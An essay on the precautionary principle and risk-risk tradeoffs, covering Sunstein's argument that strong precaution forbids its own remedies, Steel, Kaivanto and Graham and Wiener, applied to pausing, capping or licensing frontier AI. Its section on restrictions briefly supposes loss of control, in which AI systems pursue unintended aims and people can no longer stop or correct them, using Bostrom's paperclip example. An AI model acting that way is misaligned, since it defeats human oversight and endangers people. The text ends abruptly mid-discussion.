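# Risk-risk tradeoffs and the objection that precaution against AI defeats itself

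## The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with activities that may cause serious harm, even when no one can yet prove that they will. It appeared in German law by the early 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, and governments have since written versions of it into treaties on marine pollution, climate change and toxic chemicals, and into the treaties of the European Union. Much of this was a response to bad experiences with waiting for proof. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos causes lung disease, for example, and by the time scientists had it, much of the damage could no longer be prevented.

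Critics object that precautions carry risks too. A government that bans one pesticide may push farmers towards a worse one. If such side effects are common, a rule against taking risks gives no guidance, because every option, including the ban, breaks it. American legal scholars developed this argument in the 1990s and early 2000s, mostly in debates about medicines, drinking water, chemicals and nuclear power. People now use it against proposals to slow or limit the development of artificial intelligence. They say that a country or company that holds back lets its rivals take the lead, gets defences against attack later, and gives up safety research that requires work with powerful models. The strength of the argument depends on its logic, on the evidence about each of these side effects, and on what one takes precaution to require.

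### The weak form and the strong form

The precautionary principle has no agreed wording. In *Whose Precaution After All?* (2003), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener cites a catalogue of 19 interpretations. Most discussions still start from the same two documents.

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to do nothing. It comes from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments agreed that, faced with "serious or irreversible damage", they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. These conditions limit the principle, as does a provision that each state applies it according to its capabilities. The condition about cost mattered to governments. Ministers at Bergen in 1990 had adopted nearly the same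 sentence without "cost-effective", and American negotiators had those words added to a similar clause in the 1992 climate treaty.

The usual example of the strong form is a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists agreed in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened them, and its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the text. When an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, the participants wrote, precautionary measures "should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They added that the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. They did not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and they set no condition about cost.

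Suppose a company wants to sell a new solvent on which nobody has good data. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a regulator may act against the solvent even though the evidence is incomplete, but she has to make the case that the measure is worth taking. If she fails, the solvent goes on sale. *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles*, course material from Penn State, also places the burden on whoever advocates the precaution. Under the strong form, the regulator must keep the solvent off the market until the company shows that it is safe. The two forms would often lead to the same decision when there is strong evidence in either direction. They lead to different decisions when evidence is missing, as it usually is for a new technology.

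The weight of the reversed burden depends on the standard of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, defenders mean that a company must prove safety up to some threshold, though they are commonly misread as requiring absolute certainty. They also argue that the reversal gives a company an incentive to study its product, whereas a company that may sell until someone else finds a problem might prefer not to look. Wiener accepts that the standard can vary, but points out that a "no harm" standard amounts to a ban, and that no activity could meet it, including medicine and manufacturing.

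Critics mostly don't object to the weak form. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls it unobjectionable. Wiener agrees but adds that it gives little help, because people never have full certainty and still need to know which action to take. Their target is the strong form, which Sunstein states more sharply than the Wingspread participants did. On his reading, a government *must* regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however thin the evidence and however high the cost, so long as the danger has some minimal scientific plausibility. The Wingspread wording leaves open which measures to take, and a warning label might satisfy it. The participants also asked for an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". A defender of Wingspread can therefore fairly complain that Sunstein has picked the version easiest to attack.

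The possible harms from AI are grave enough that omitting the word "serious" from the strong precautionary principle makes little difference. Applied to AI, the principle requires developers to restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown it to be safe.

### Risks on both sides

Doctors have long faced the problem that the critics describe. Taking a daily aspirin lowers a person's chance of a heart attack but raises the chance of serious bleeding in the stomach or gut. The heart attack is the target risk, which the measure is meant to reduce, and the bleeding is a countervailing risk, which the measure creates or increases. A choice in which lowering one risk raises another is called a risk-risk tradeoff.

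Whether it is sensible to take aspirin depends on the sizes of the benefit and the risk. Oxman (2023) describes patients for whom the benefit clearly outweighs the bleeding, and most of them would choose the drug. People over 50 without symptoms of heart disease face the same kind of side effect, but for them the reduction in heart attacks is nearly equal to the increase in serious bleeds, so some would take aspirin and some would not.

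The terms "target risk" and "countervailing risk" come from work by Wiener and John Graham, who applied the medical idea to government. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) uses airbags as an example ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical care). According to the US transport department's 1997 figures, driver-side airbags had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or nearly 80 lives saved for each death. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five lives saved for each death. Pointing out that airbags also kill people would have been correct for both kinds, but almost useless to a regulator without these figures.

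Wiener is more careful on this point than some who have borrowed his vocabulary. He writes that regulation had almost surely helped more than it hurt over the previous three decades, though he concedes that this is hard to test. He also expects that some alleged tradeoffs, including some of his own examples, are exaggerated. He concludes that regulators should look for countervailing risks and measure them.

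### Risk, uncertainty and two ways to choose

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where probabilities can be measured. House fires are an example, because insurers know roughly how many houses burn down in a year. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can quantify the likelihood. In what is called Knightian uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Most real cases fall between the two, because people often have a vague sense that one outcome is likelier than another without having a number they could defend.

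A danger that has not been quantified is easy to leave out of the calculation. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, reports that the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements, saying it could not quantify the risk. He calls a general policy of ignoring such harms "literally a recipe for disaster".

The two situations suggest different rules for choosing. One rule is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The other rule, maximin, is to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table below, higher numbers are better. The first two rows use payoffs from the encyclopedia's article, and the last row changes one payoff to show how a disaster affects the comparison.

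| Option | Payoff in scenario 1 | Payoff in scenario 2 | Worst outcome | Expected value if scenario 1 is 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.99 |
| Bold | 15 | 5 | 5 | 14.90 |
| Bold, with a disaster | 15 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 4.85 |

Someone who follows maximin compares the worst outcomes, 6 and 5, and chooses the cautious option over the bold one. This gives up a likely 15 to avoid losing one point in the bad scenario, which looks absurd if that scenario has a probability of one in a hundred. The bold option has the higher expected value as long as the probability of the good scenario is above one in nine.

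When the row includes a possible disaster, expected value favours the cautious option instead, by 6.99 to 4.85. One can therefore be very careful about catastrophe without giving up ordinary calculation. But the result depends on a small probability, because the bold option is still better if the chance of disaster is below about 0.8 per cent. A person facing Knightian uncertainty cannot say whether the chance is above or below that threshold. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, not probabilities, which is why defenders of precaution turn to it when the stakes are extreme. Some critics of precaution, including Sunstein, also allow an exception for catastrophe.

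The table gives the cautious option no outcome worse than a 6, which assumes that the option really is cautious. In a risk-risk tradeoff, that assumption is in dispute.

### What people want to restrict, and how

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and it stops being a frontier model when better ones overtake it. Developers train it on huge quantities of text and other data, and its abilities emerge from that training instead of being programmed one by one. Training takes so much computing power, or compute, that only a small number of companies can afford it. Most proposals for restriction focus on frontier models because new abilities are likely to appear there first and a regulator has few developers to watch.

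Loss of control is the outcome in which AI systems pursue aims people did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. Developers can test how a model behaves, but they know much less about what it would do in untested situations or with more power to act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a system that is given the task of making as many paper clips as possible and ruins everything else in the process. There are no past cases from which to compute the probability of such an outcome. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, notes that many experts think AI could cause a catastrophe but cannot quantify the chance with any confidence. Loss of control is therefore close to a case of Knightian uncertainty. It is the most discussed target risk of AI restriction, though proposals also aim to prevent misuse, such as help with weapons or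 cyberattacks.

A restriction is any deliberate limit on building or releasing AI. In a pause, developers stop training models above some level of capability, for a fixed period or until they have met some condition. A cap on research compute limits the computing power that developers may use for research. It is one means of pacing, which is running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it. In a delayed release, the developer withholds a finished model from the public, perhaps while a few outsiders test it. Under licensing, a developer must present evidence to an authority and get its permission before training or releasing a frontier model, much as a drug company must before marketing a medicine.

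Licensing comes nearest to the strong precautionary principle, since the developer carries the burden of proof. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a blog essay against making precaution the default for AI policy, calls this "permissioned innovation" and argues for letting developers experiment freely and dealing with most harms as they appear. A pause or a delayed release can rest on either form of the principle, depending on who has to show what before it ends. A developer that delays a release can continue its research, whereas a cap on research compute may slow safety work along with everything else unless the rule exempts it. Any of these measures may bind one company, one country or many countries jointly, so a claim about how "restriction" affects the balance between rivals is hard to assess unless it specifies the restriction and who is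 bound by it. Proponents of the objection tend to state it more broadly, in roughly these terms.

Every limit on AI reduces one danger but increases others, because rivals who accept no limit gain an advantage, defenders get their tools late, and safety researchers lose the models they need to study. Those dangers can also kill people, so anyone who requires proof that AI is safe before it proceeds must also require proof that the restriction is safe, and nobody can provide it. A principle that rules out both proceeding and restricting gives no reason to choose either, so "better safe than sorry" is not an argument for restricting AI.

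## Why strong precaution forbids its own remedies

Sunstein gave the general form of this argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), where he claims that the strong precautionary principle recommends nothing if people apply it to everything it covers. Critics of precaution usually object that it is expensive or slows progress. Sunstein's cases are drinking water, power stations and genetically modified crops. He had published a shorter version of the argument in 2002, and he returned to the subject in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*.

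### The proof

1. The strong precautionary principle forbids any course of action that carries a possible risk of serious harm, unless someone has first shown that it is safe.
2. A government faced with a risky activity must take some course of action. It can leave the activity alone, ban it, or regulate it to some degree.
3. Each of these courses carries a possible risk of serious harm, and nobody can show that it doesn't.
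4. Therefore the strong precautionary principle forbids everything the government could do, including nothing.

Sunstein (2008) writes in *Precautions & nature* that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of its premises.

Premise 3 is the empirical claim, and Sunstein gives three reasons to believe it. First, a restriction can deprive people of benefits. Requiring years of testing for a new medicine protects patients from a bad drug, but other patients may die waiting for a good one. Second, a restriction can push people towards dangerous substitutes. Many of the replacements for asbestos, for example, were known to be carcinogenic. Third, a restriction costs money, some of which people would have spent on staying healthy.

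He says lost benefits and substitute risks are the norm. He supports this with many cases rather than a survey, so anyone who uses the proof has to check that premise 3 is true of the case at hand.

### Arsenic and nuclear power

In 2001 the American government was deciding whether to cut the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the estimates Sunstein uses, the stricter limit would save between 5 and 112 lives a year and cost more than $200 million a year. Nobody could rule out 112, so a follower of the strong precautionary principle would demand the stricter limit.

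But the stricter limit carried risks too. Christine Todd Whitman, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency, said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers dug wells, and the well water was worse than what the companies had supplied. The $200 million cost could also cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites economists' estimates that regulation causes one such death for every $7 million to $50 million or so spent, which would mean that the arsenic limit causes between 4 and 28 deaths a year.

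He doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and he notes that some economists think the effect unlikely. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe the effect is real. The strong principle forbids anything that might cause harm, so it rules out the old limit because of the possible 112 deaths and the new one because of the possible 28.

A regulator free to compare the two would do better. If the stricter limit would save near 112 lives, it is worth having even on the worst estimate of how much its cost harms health, unless a great many people end up drinking from bad wells. If it would save near 5, it may do more harm than good. So she would look for better evidence on how many lives the limit would save and how many towns would lose their water company. Under the strong principle, that evidence would matter only if it proved safety.

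Nuclear power is a similar case, since both using reactors and banning them could lead to catastrophe. Nobody can prove that a reactor will never have a disastrous accident. A country that bans reactors still needs electricity, and Sunstein expected it to burn more coal, which adds to global warming. Strong precaution therefore forbids both the reactors and the ban.

Sunstein granted that a country could sensibly avoid both dangers by turning to solar power, but he thought this raised problems of feasibility and expense. That was a fair answer in 2003. Solar power has since become much cheaper, and in some countries a ban on reactors may no longer mean more coal. Premise 3 can therefore stop being true of a particular case.

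### Why the principle still seems to give advice

A legislator who bans a pesticide on precautionary grounds doesn't feel paralysed. Sunstein thinks this is because she is looking at only some of the risks. Sometimes people do this on purpose. For example, he says European farmers invoke precaution to hold off American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops. But he mostly blames habits of thought that psychologists had already documented.

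Two habits of thought make the status quo look free of risk. One is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing something more than one likes gaining the same thing. If a new drug kills a patient, people see a loss. If a patient dies because the regulator has not yet approved a drug, nothing seems to have changed, since she was already ill. Someone who notices only the first kind of death will think slow approval is the safe choice. The other habit is trust in nature, and many people suppose that danger comes mainly from human interference. Sunstein regards this as a myth, because natural processes are often dangerous and human interventions often make people safer.

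People also judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall examples. Plane crashes come to mind more easily than heat waves, so the public worries more about flying, although heat waves can be more dangerous. And when an outcome is frightening enough, people may stop asking how likely it is. In October 2002, sniper attacks around Washington, D.C., led residents to take far more precautions than the odds justified. Sunstein thinks it highly likely that some of these precautions, such as extra driving, increased their risk.

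The last habit is attending to one part of a system and missing the effects elsewhere. Sunstein's example of how precaution can hurt poor countries also illustrates this habit. European officials set strict limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in some imported foods. On one projection, the limits would prevent one death a year in the European Union, where about 33,000 people a year were dying of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the Union by 64 per cent. An official who thinks only about European health would miss the harm to African farmers.

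This account explains why people overlook countervailing risks, but it can't show that any particular fear is exaggerated. Plane crashes are vivid, for example, but some planes really are unsafe. The psychology can also work against precaution. Sunstein concedes that officials can be short-sighted, and that people tend to be unrealistically optimistic and play down risks they find uncomfortable, as workers in dangerous jobs do. Those tendencies would lead a government to do too little about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. In the debate about AI, a rival country's new model is a recent and vivid event, whereas nobody can remember a loss of control, so the ease of recalling examples quite possibly favours the opponents of restriction.

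### What the proof leaves standing

The proof refutes only the strong precautionary principle. The weak form neither requires nor forbids any particular measure, so no contradiction can arise. Sunstein thinks the weak form is useful against people who demand certainty, such as the nearly one-fifth of Americans who agreed in a 1998 survey that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until "we are sure" that it is really a problem. He also approves of most of the European Commission's guidelines of 2000, under which officials examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting.

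Maximin also survives this objection, because there is always some option whose worst outcome is at least as good as any other's. Sunstein responds that if precaution is really maximin under another name, its defenders should argue for maximin openly. He also warns that regulators who plan for the worst case will spend too much on the dangers they understand least, when it would sometimes be better to learn more about them.

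A defender of the strong principle might instead argue that premise 1 is too broad. The Wingspread participants wrote about "activities", and presumably had factories in mind rather than environment agencies. A rule that binds companies and exempts regulators never contradicts itself, because it always favours restriction. But its defender has to explain why harm from regulation should count for less than harm from industry.

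Some philosophers answer that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that this distinction works against them. A government acts when it enacts a regulation, so any harm the regulation causes would fall under the weightier duty not to do harm. Steel also rejects the philosopher Per Sandin's proposal to judge a precaution only against the danger in question at the time. If a surgeon gives a patient antibiotics to prevent infection, Sandin's view leaves out the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nobody has a good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect when deciding how surgeons should prescribe. Critics of precaution such as Sunstein would say that Sandin's proposal takes the narrow view they object to.

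### Asking for more evidence

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, deny that anyone with authority ever proposed a rule under which a bare possibility of harm is enough to require precaution. They agree that it would be absurd to ban a hypothetical food colouring with a one in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of giving a person cancer over a lifetime. Swedish fishermen complained in the 1990s that under the precautionary principle nobody could fish at all.

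They propose two ways to avoid such results. Legislators could state how much evidence of harm a regulator needs before she acts, with a phrase such as "strong scientific evidence". Or they could set a probability below which she ignores a risk. She would only have to judge whether the risk's probability is below that threshold, not calculate it.

A threshold of this kind removes far-fetched risks on both sides, including many alleged countervailing risks. But as Steel observes, the contradiction remains whenever the harm from the precaution also passes the threshold. For example, the harm from coal smoke would pass any test of evidence that the risk of a reactor accident passes.

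Raising the threshold also creates a problem for people who want to restrict AI. Since there are no past cases of loss of control, a demanding test might exclude the danger they worry about. Some side effects of restriction, such as slower progress in medicine, have precedents and might pass the test.

Sandin and colleagues respond separately to the charge that precaution increases danger. For example, a poor country that bans a pesticide may suffer crop failure and then famine. They blame this on defining the problem too narrowly, and say that a person who maximises expected value would make the same mistake if she left out nutrition. They are right, but this doesn't answer Sunstein, who argues that precaution leads to paralysis when all the risks are taken into account.

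They also advise people to apply the precautionary principle to the precautions themselves. This leads to paralysis if the threshold for action is very low, but a higher threshold rules out only some precautions.

### Steel's test of consistency

Steel turns much the same advice into a formal requirement. He treats the precautionary principle as a template with three adjustable parts: how much must be known, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. One version he gives bans any activity that might cause irreversible harm. A milder one requires people to replace an activity with a feasible alternative if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will cause such harm.

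His central demand is proportionality, meaning that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He breaks this down into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

Nuclear power illustrates the test. Suppose a campaigner argues that governments must ban reactors because they must ban anything that might cause a catastrophe. If the ban would mean more coal, and more coal might lead to a climate catastrophe, her rule also forbids the ban, so she can't use it. A more modest rule might require operators to adopt feasible safeguards wherever there is some evidence of a catastrophic risk. That rule supports strong containment buildings and regular inspections, and she can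 use it without contradicting herself because there is no evidence that inspecting a reactor causes catastrophes.

Steel writes about environmental policy, but the test carries over to AI. Someone might want one country to halt frontier training because it might possibly end in catastrophe. If the halt might possibly end in catastrophe too, for instance by helping an authoritarian rival, the same rule counts against the halt. A requirement to test models before release is less exposed to this problem, because it is harder to describe how a few weeks of testing would cause a catastrophe.

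Consistency answers the charge that precaution must contradict itself, but it doesn't by itself settle which version to use. One person might set the evidence condition so that loss of control meets it and an authoritarian lead doesn't, while another does the reverse. Each would have a consistent rule, but they would disagree about the same proposal. Steel limits the choice by adding that people should avoid versions under which scientific uncertainty leads to inaction, and he leaves much to the details of each case. Deciding between the two people would still mean judging which danger is better supported and which is worse. Sunstein expected something like this, writing that an amended principle can avoid paralysis but then looks more and more like weighing the benefits of regulation against its costs.

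The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes a narrower principle that applies maximin only under a few restrictive conditions. It also avoids the contradiction, though Steel thinks it does so by covering only easy cases.

Martin Peterson, who had helped write the 2002 defence, later also called the principle incoherent, but for a different reason from Sunstein's. In "The Precautionary Principle is Incoherent", he argued that it cannot work as a rule for choosing actions because it conflicts with well-established requirements of decision theory. In his view, it can only guide people's beliefs or serve as a meta-principle, which governs the choice of decision rules. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, published in *Risk Analysis*, disputes his argument. That dispute doesn't depend on whether regulations have dangerous side effects, so evidence that a restriction on AI would help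 rivals has no bearing on it.

### Two ways to be wrong

In 2013 a group of industrial companies opposed to precaution began to promote the innovation principle, under which EU institutions would assess and address the effect of any proposed rule on innovation. The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) compares it with the precautionary principle as a guide to regulating AI, and finds that the weak forms of the two are compatible. A regulator who follows either weak form has to weigh the consequences of restricting something harmless and of permitting something harmful.

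Kaivanto's method is signal detection theory, which statisticians use to decide when an uncertain reading should trigger a response. The regulator has some evidence about a technology. She asks how many times likelier that evidence would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless, and she restricts the technology if the answer is above a threshold:

threshold = (probability that it is harmless ÷ probability that it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly restricting ÷ cost of wrongly permitting)

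Each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right decision in the same circumstances. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves, and assume a 10 per cent chance that the technology is harmful.

| Case | Cost of wrongly restricting | Cost of wrongly permitting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Permitting is the graver mistake | 1 | 100 | 0.09 |
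| Restricting is the graver mistake | 100 | 1 | 900 |
| As in the second row, with a countervailing risk of 20 | 21 | 80 | 2.4 |

With equal costs, the regulator restricts the technology only if the evidence is more than nine times as likely if the technology is harmful as if it is safe. In the second row, she restricts it even when the evidence favors safety by ten to one. In the third, she permits it unless the evidence of harm is overwhelming.

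When wrongly permitting is sufficiently worse than wrongly restricting, or the reverse, hardly any evidence a decision-maker could gather now would change her decision, so she has no reason to wait for more. If wrongly permitting is much worse, she should restrict without delay, as under the weak precautionary principle. If wrongly restricting is much worse, she should permit without delay, as under the weak innovation principle.

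The last row adds a countervailing risk, which arises whenever she restricts, rightly or wrongly. It raises the loss from wrongly restricting from 1 to 21. It also lowers the extra loss from wrongly permitting from 100 to 80, since restricting would itself have caused a loss of 20. The threshold rises from 0.09 to 2.4, so she now needs evidence that points towards harm. If the countervailing risk were as large as the harm the restriction prevents, no evidence would justify restricting.

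Kaivanto thinks the strong forms are incompatible. Their supporters hold that no benefit could outweigh the loss of something they value, such as a species or the freedom to innovate. In the formula this amounts to an infinite cost, and if two people put infinite costs on opposite sides, the formula cannot weigh one against the other.

The formula needs probabilities and estimates of the damage from errors, and nobody has defensible figures for loss of control. Its structure is still useful because a regulator who applies it has to specify which measure they are considering, and a mistaken three-month delay does much less damage than a mistaken ban.

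Kaivanto also discusses regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products on a limited scale while a regulator watches. The limited scale reduces the harm from a mistake while the companies and the regulator learn. Kaivanto expects sandboxes to work for particular uses of AI, but not for general-purpose models.

### The same proof against a rule of never impeding innovation

The proof works equally well against the opposite rule, that governments must never do anything that might impede innovation. Someone might adopt that rule in response to Sunstein.

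1. The rule forbids any course of action that might seriously impede innovation.
2. A government must either restrict a new technology to some degree or leave it alone.
3. Restricting the technology might impede innovation, because developers can do less. Leaving it alone might also impede innovation, because an accident can turn the public and legislators against the whole field.
4. Therefore the rule forbids both.

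The history of medicine supports premise 3, because light regulation in one place led to heavier regulation in another. Around 1960, doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severe defects. In response, the US Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. Economists have blamed that law for part of the delay in new medicines that Sunstein describes.

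Few people state the rule so bluntly. Advocates of "permissionless innovation" usually say that governments should allow new technologies by default, unless there is a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. This avoids the contradiction by putting the whole burden of proof on one side, as does a strong precautionary principle that binds only companies. Its defenders must likewise explain why harm from a new technology should count for less than harm from a restriction. They might say that most inventions turn out well, or that developers correct mistakes faster than legislators do. These are empirical claims, and they may be true of new software in general but false of a frontier model.

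Opponents of AI restriction therefore can't use Sunstein's proof to show that development should go ahead. Nobody can prove that restricting AI is safe or that leaving it unrestricted is safe, so the proof rules out both. Anyone who concludes that developers should be left alone is assuming a default that the proof doesn't establish.

Sunstein offers no replacement for the precautionary principle. He recommends only that regulators take a wide view of the risks and weigh them against one another, which requires estimating the size and likelihood of each. An opponent of restriction who mentions rivals, delayed defences or lost safety research gives regulators a reason to make those estimates for the proposed measure. The same objection can be raised against a two-week delay for outside testing and a ten-year halt in every country, though the estimates would be very different.

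## How to weigh the risks a restriction creates

The usual method for making such estimates comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener 1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The analyst starts with the target risk and asks what people would do differently if the measure came into force. She lists the dangers those changes would create or increase, estimates how much each would rise, and compares the total with the fall in the target risk. Then she looks for a version of the measure that would do better.

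### Four kinds of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) describes cases that fit each category. For example, an offset occurred when American regulators banned cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, and consumers switched to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer too. A pause in AI training could have a similar effect. Chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so developers might make a much larger jump in capability when it ended, with less time to notice problems along the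 way. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists this "hardware overhang" among the factors that could increase AI risk.

Reducing chlorine in drinking water can substitute one risk for another. Chlorine may cause some cancers, but a town that uses less of it may expose the same residents to infections. McAleese thinks a superintelligent AI could reduce most other threats to humanity's survival. If so, delaying it would protect people from loss of control but leave them exposed for longer to threats such as engineered pathogens.

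Recycling lead batteries keeps lead away from most people, but the smelters release some of it, and their workers and neighbours breathe it in. This is a transfer, because the risk of lead poisoning has moved from one group to another. A similar transfer might happen if one country banned companies from trying out unproven medical chatbots on patients. The companies could go to a country without such a ban, where other patients would get the same bad advice.

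In a transformation, the harm and the victims both change. Stricter fuel economy standards reduce pollution for everyone, but may put more drivers in small cars that protect them less in a crash. The two groups overlap, as Rascoff and Revesz point out, because drivers also breathe the air. A government that delays a model because criminals could use it to rob the country's banks might also delay a treatment for patients abroad.

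The category affects how hard the comparison is. With an offset, the analyst can compare cancers with cancers. With a substitution, she needs a common scale for unlike harms. With a transfer or a transformation, someone also has to decide whether it is fair to endanger one group to protect another, and the people who would bear the new risk may have no say. For example, an American cap on AI research might affect people in Taiwan or Kenya, who have no vote on the cap or on a decision to leave AI unrestricted.

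Sometimes a government can avoid the tradeoff with a risk-superior option, a measure that lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk. For example, it could require developers to protect a frontier model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run a copy of the model needs them. Protecting them would make it harder for criminals to misuse the model and for a rival state to catch up by stealing it. Such a rule might still be expensive, and it might lower the target risk by less than a harsher one. Graham and Wiener think officials often don't look for these options. If the people who would bear a countervailing risk are absent from the discussion, an official has little reason to look for a way to spare them.

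### The balance

An ancillary benefit is a fall in some other risk that the restriction didn't aim at. With this term included, the balance is:

net effect = fall in target risk + ancillary benefits − rise in countervailing risks

A restriction does more good than harm if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected harm it creates. Each is the change in a harm's probability multiplied by the size of that harm.

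Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a harm of size 1,000 from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, an expected gain of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The rule also raises the chance of a harm of size 500 from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, an expected loss of 0.02 × 500 = 10. If there are no ancillary benefits, the net expected gain is 10. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be thousands of deaths or any other measure that applies to both harms.

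| What changes | Fall in target risk | Ancillary benefits | Rise in countervailing risk | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| The rule cuts the target risk only to 4.5% | 5 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| The countervailing risk rises to 6% | 20 | 0 | 25 | −5 |
| The countervailing harm is 1,200 | 20 | 0 | 24 | −4 |
| The target risk falls to 3.6% and the countervailing risk rises to 4.2% | 14 | 0 | 16 | −2 |
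| As in the row above, and the rule cuts another harm of 200 from 4% to 1% | 14 | 6 | 16 | +4 |

A single estimate has to be quite wrong before the rule becomes a mistake. The countervailing risk would have to be above 5 per cent instead of the estimated 3, or the harm more than twice as bad. But two smaller errors together are enough, as in the fifth row, and a modest ancillary benefit can then make the rule worthwhile again.

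For each risk, only the change in percentage points matters. A rule that raises the countervailing risk from 1 to 3 per cent and lowers the target risk from 5 to 3 per cent changes both by two points, though an opponent could truthfully say that it triples the first and cuts the second by only two-fifths. If the countervailing risk instead rose from 30 to 32 per cent, the rule would still add 10 to the expected harm. So the claim that a rival state is likely to overtake a country that restricts AI is a reason against the restriction only if the rival would be less likely to overtake it without the restriction.

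Even without defensible probabilities for loss of control, two people can use the formula to find where they disagree. One might think a licensing rule would hardly reduce the risk of loss of control, while the other thinks it would hardly help rivals. They could then look for evidence on those two points.

### Counting the benefits too

Rascoff and Revesz argue that risk-risk analysis, in practice, left out the beneficial side effects of regulation. When Sunstein described such tradeoffs, he did not mention regulations that also lower other risks. Judges who sent regulations back to agencies because of side effects considered only the harmful ones. In the 1990s Congress debated several bills that would have made agencies report the "substitution risks" of new rules, but none mentioned unexpected benefits. By the time Rascoff and Revesz wrote, Graham was running the federal office that reviews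 new regulations, so the omission could affect real decisions.

There were many side benefits to count. American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, introduced to clean the air, also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied the effects of tighter ozone standards, it predicted that power companies would switch from coal to cleaner fuels but did not count the resulting fall in greenhouse gases. Even thalidomide had a good side effect, and in 1998 American regulators approved it for a painful complication of leprosy.

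Rascoff and Revesz blame the method's history. It developed under the Reagan administration and again after Republicans won the 1994 elections, when its users wanted reasons to regulate less. This may well be true, but it wouldn't justify dismissing a particular countervailing risk, since people looking for reasons to deregulate can find real ones.

Graham and Wiener had considered such benefits, which they called "coincident risk reductions", but expected them to be rarer than countervailing risks. They argued that organised groups press officials to remove risks from their members, and officials ignore the unorganised people on whom the risks then fall. They thought nobody would press for accidental benefits to strangers, and that officials who did notice such a benefit would ask the people who gained for support in return, or narrow the rule to avoid giving the benefit away.

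Rascoff and Revesz reply that this covers only transfers and transformations, because no group would lobby to replace one danger to itself with another. They add that a group has good reason to prefer a rule with accidental benefits, since the people who gain may become allies. They also see no reason for an official to work to remove a benefit that does her no harm, and often she couldn't remove it. For example, if power stations burn less coal to reduce sulphur, they will also emit less carbon dioxide.

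I think they win this exchange, though they show less than that the two kinds of side effect are equally common. 

Like Sunstein, they offer a collection of cases rather than a survey, so their conclusion is modest. Under what they call the mirror image principle, an analyst should apply the same standard to good and bad side effects. She can ignore effects that depend on a long chain of events only if she ignores both the good and the bad ones.

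This principle matters a great deal for AI because the side effects in dispute are often remote. If a critic counts the chance that a cap on research compute lets a rival take the lead and entrench its power, a supporter may count the chance that the cap leads to a treaty that later prevents a war. Some possible ancillary benefits are much more direct. For example, a few weeks of testing for signs of loss of control may also reveal that a model gives dangerous medical advice, and a slower pace would give hospitals and banks more time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

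### The time spent in danger

The balance above leaves out how long people live with each danger, and a restriction can change that. McAleese's rule of thumb is that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower the total risk to humanity's survival if the risk from AI is large compared with the sum of the others, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is small. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner use a more general model to argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

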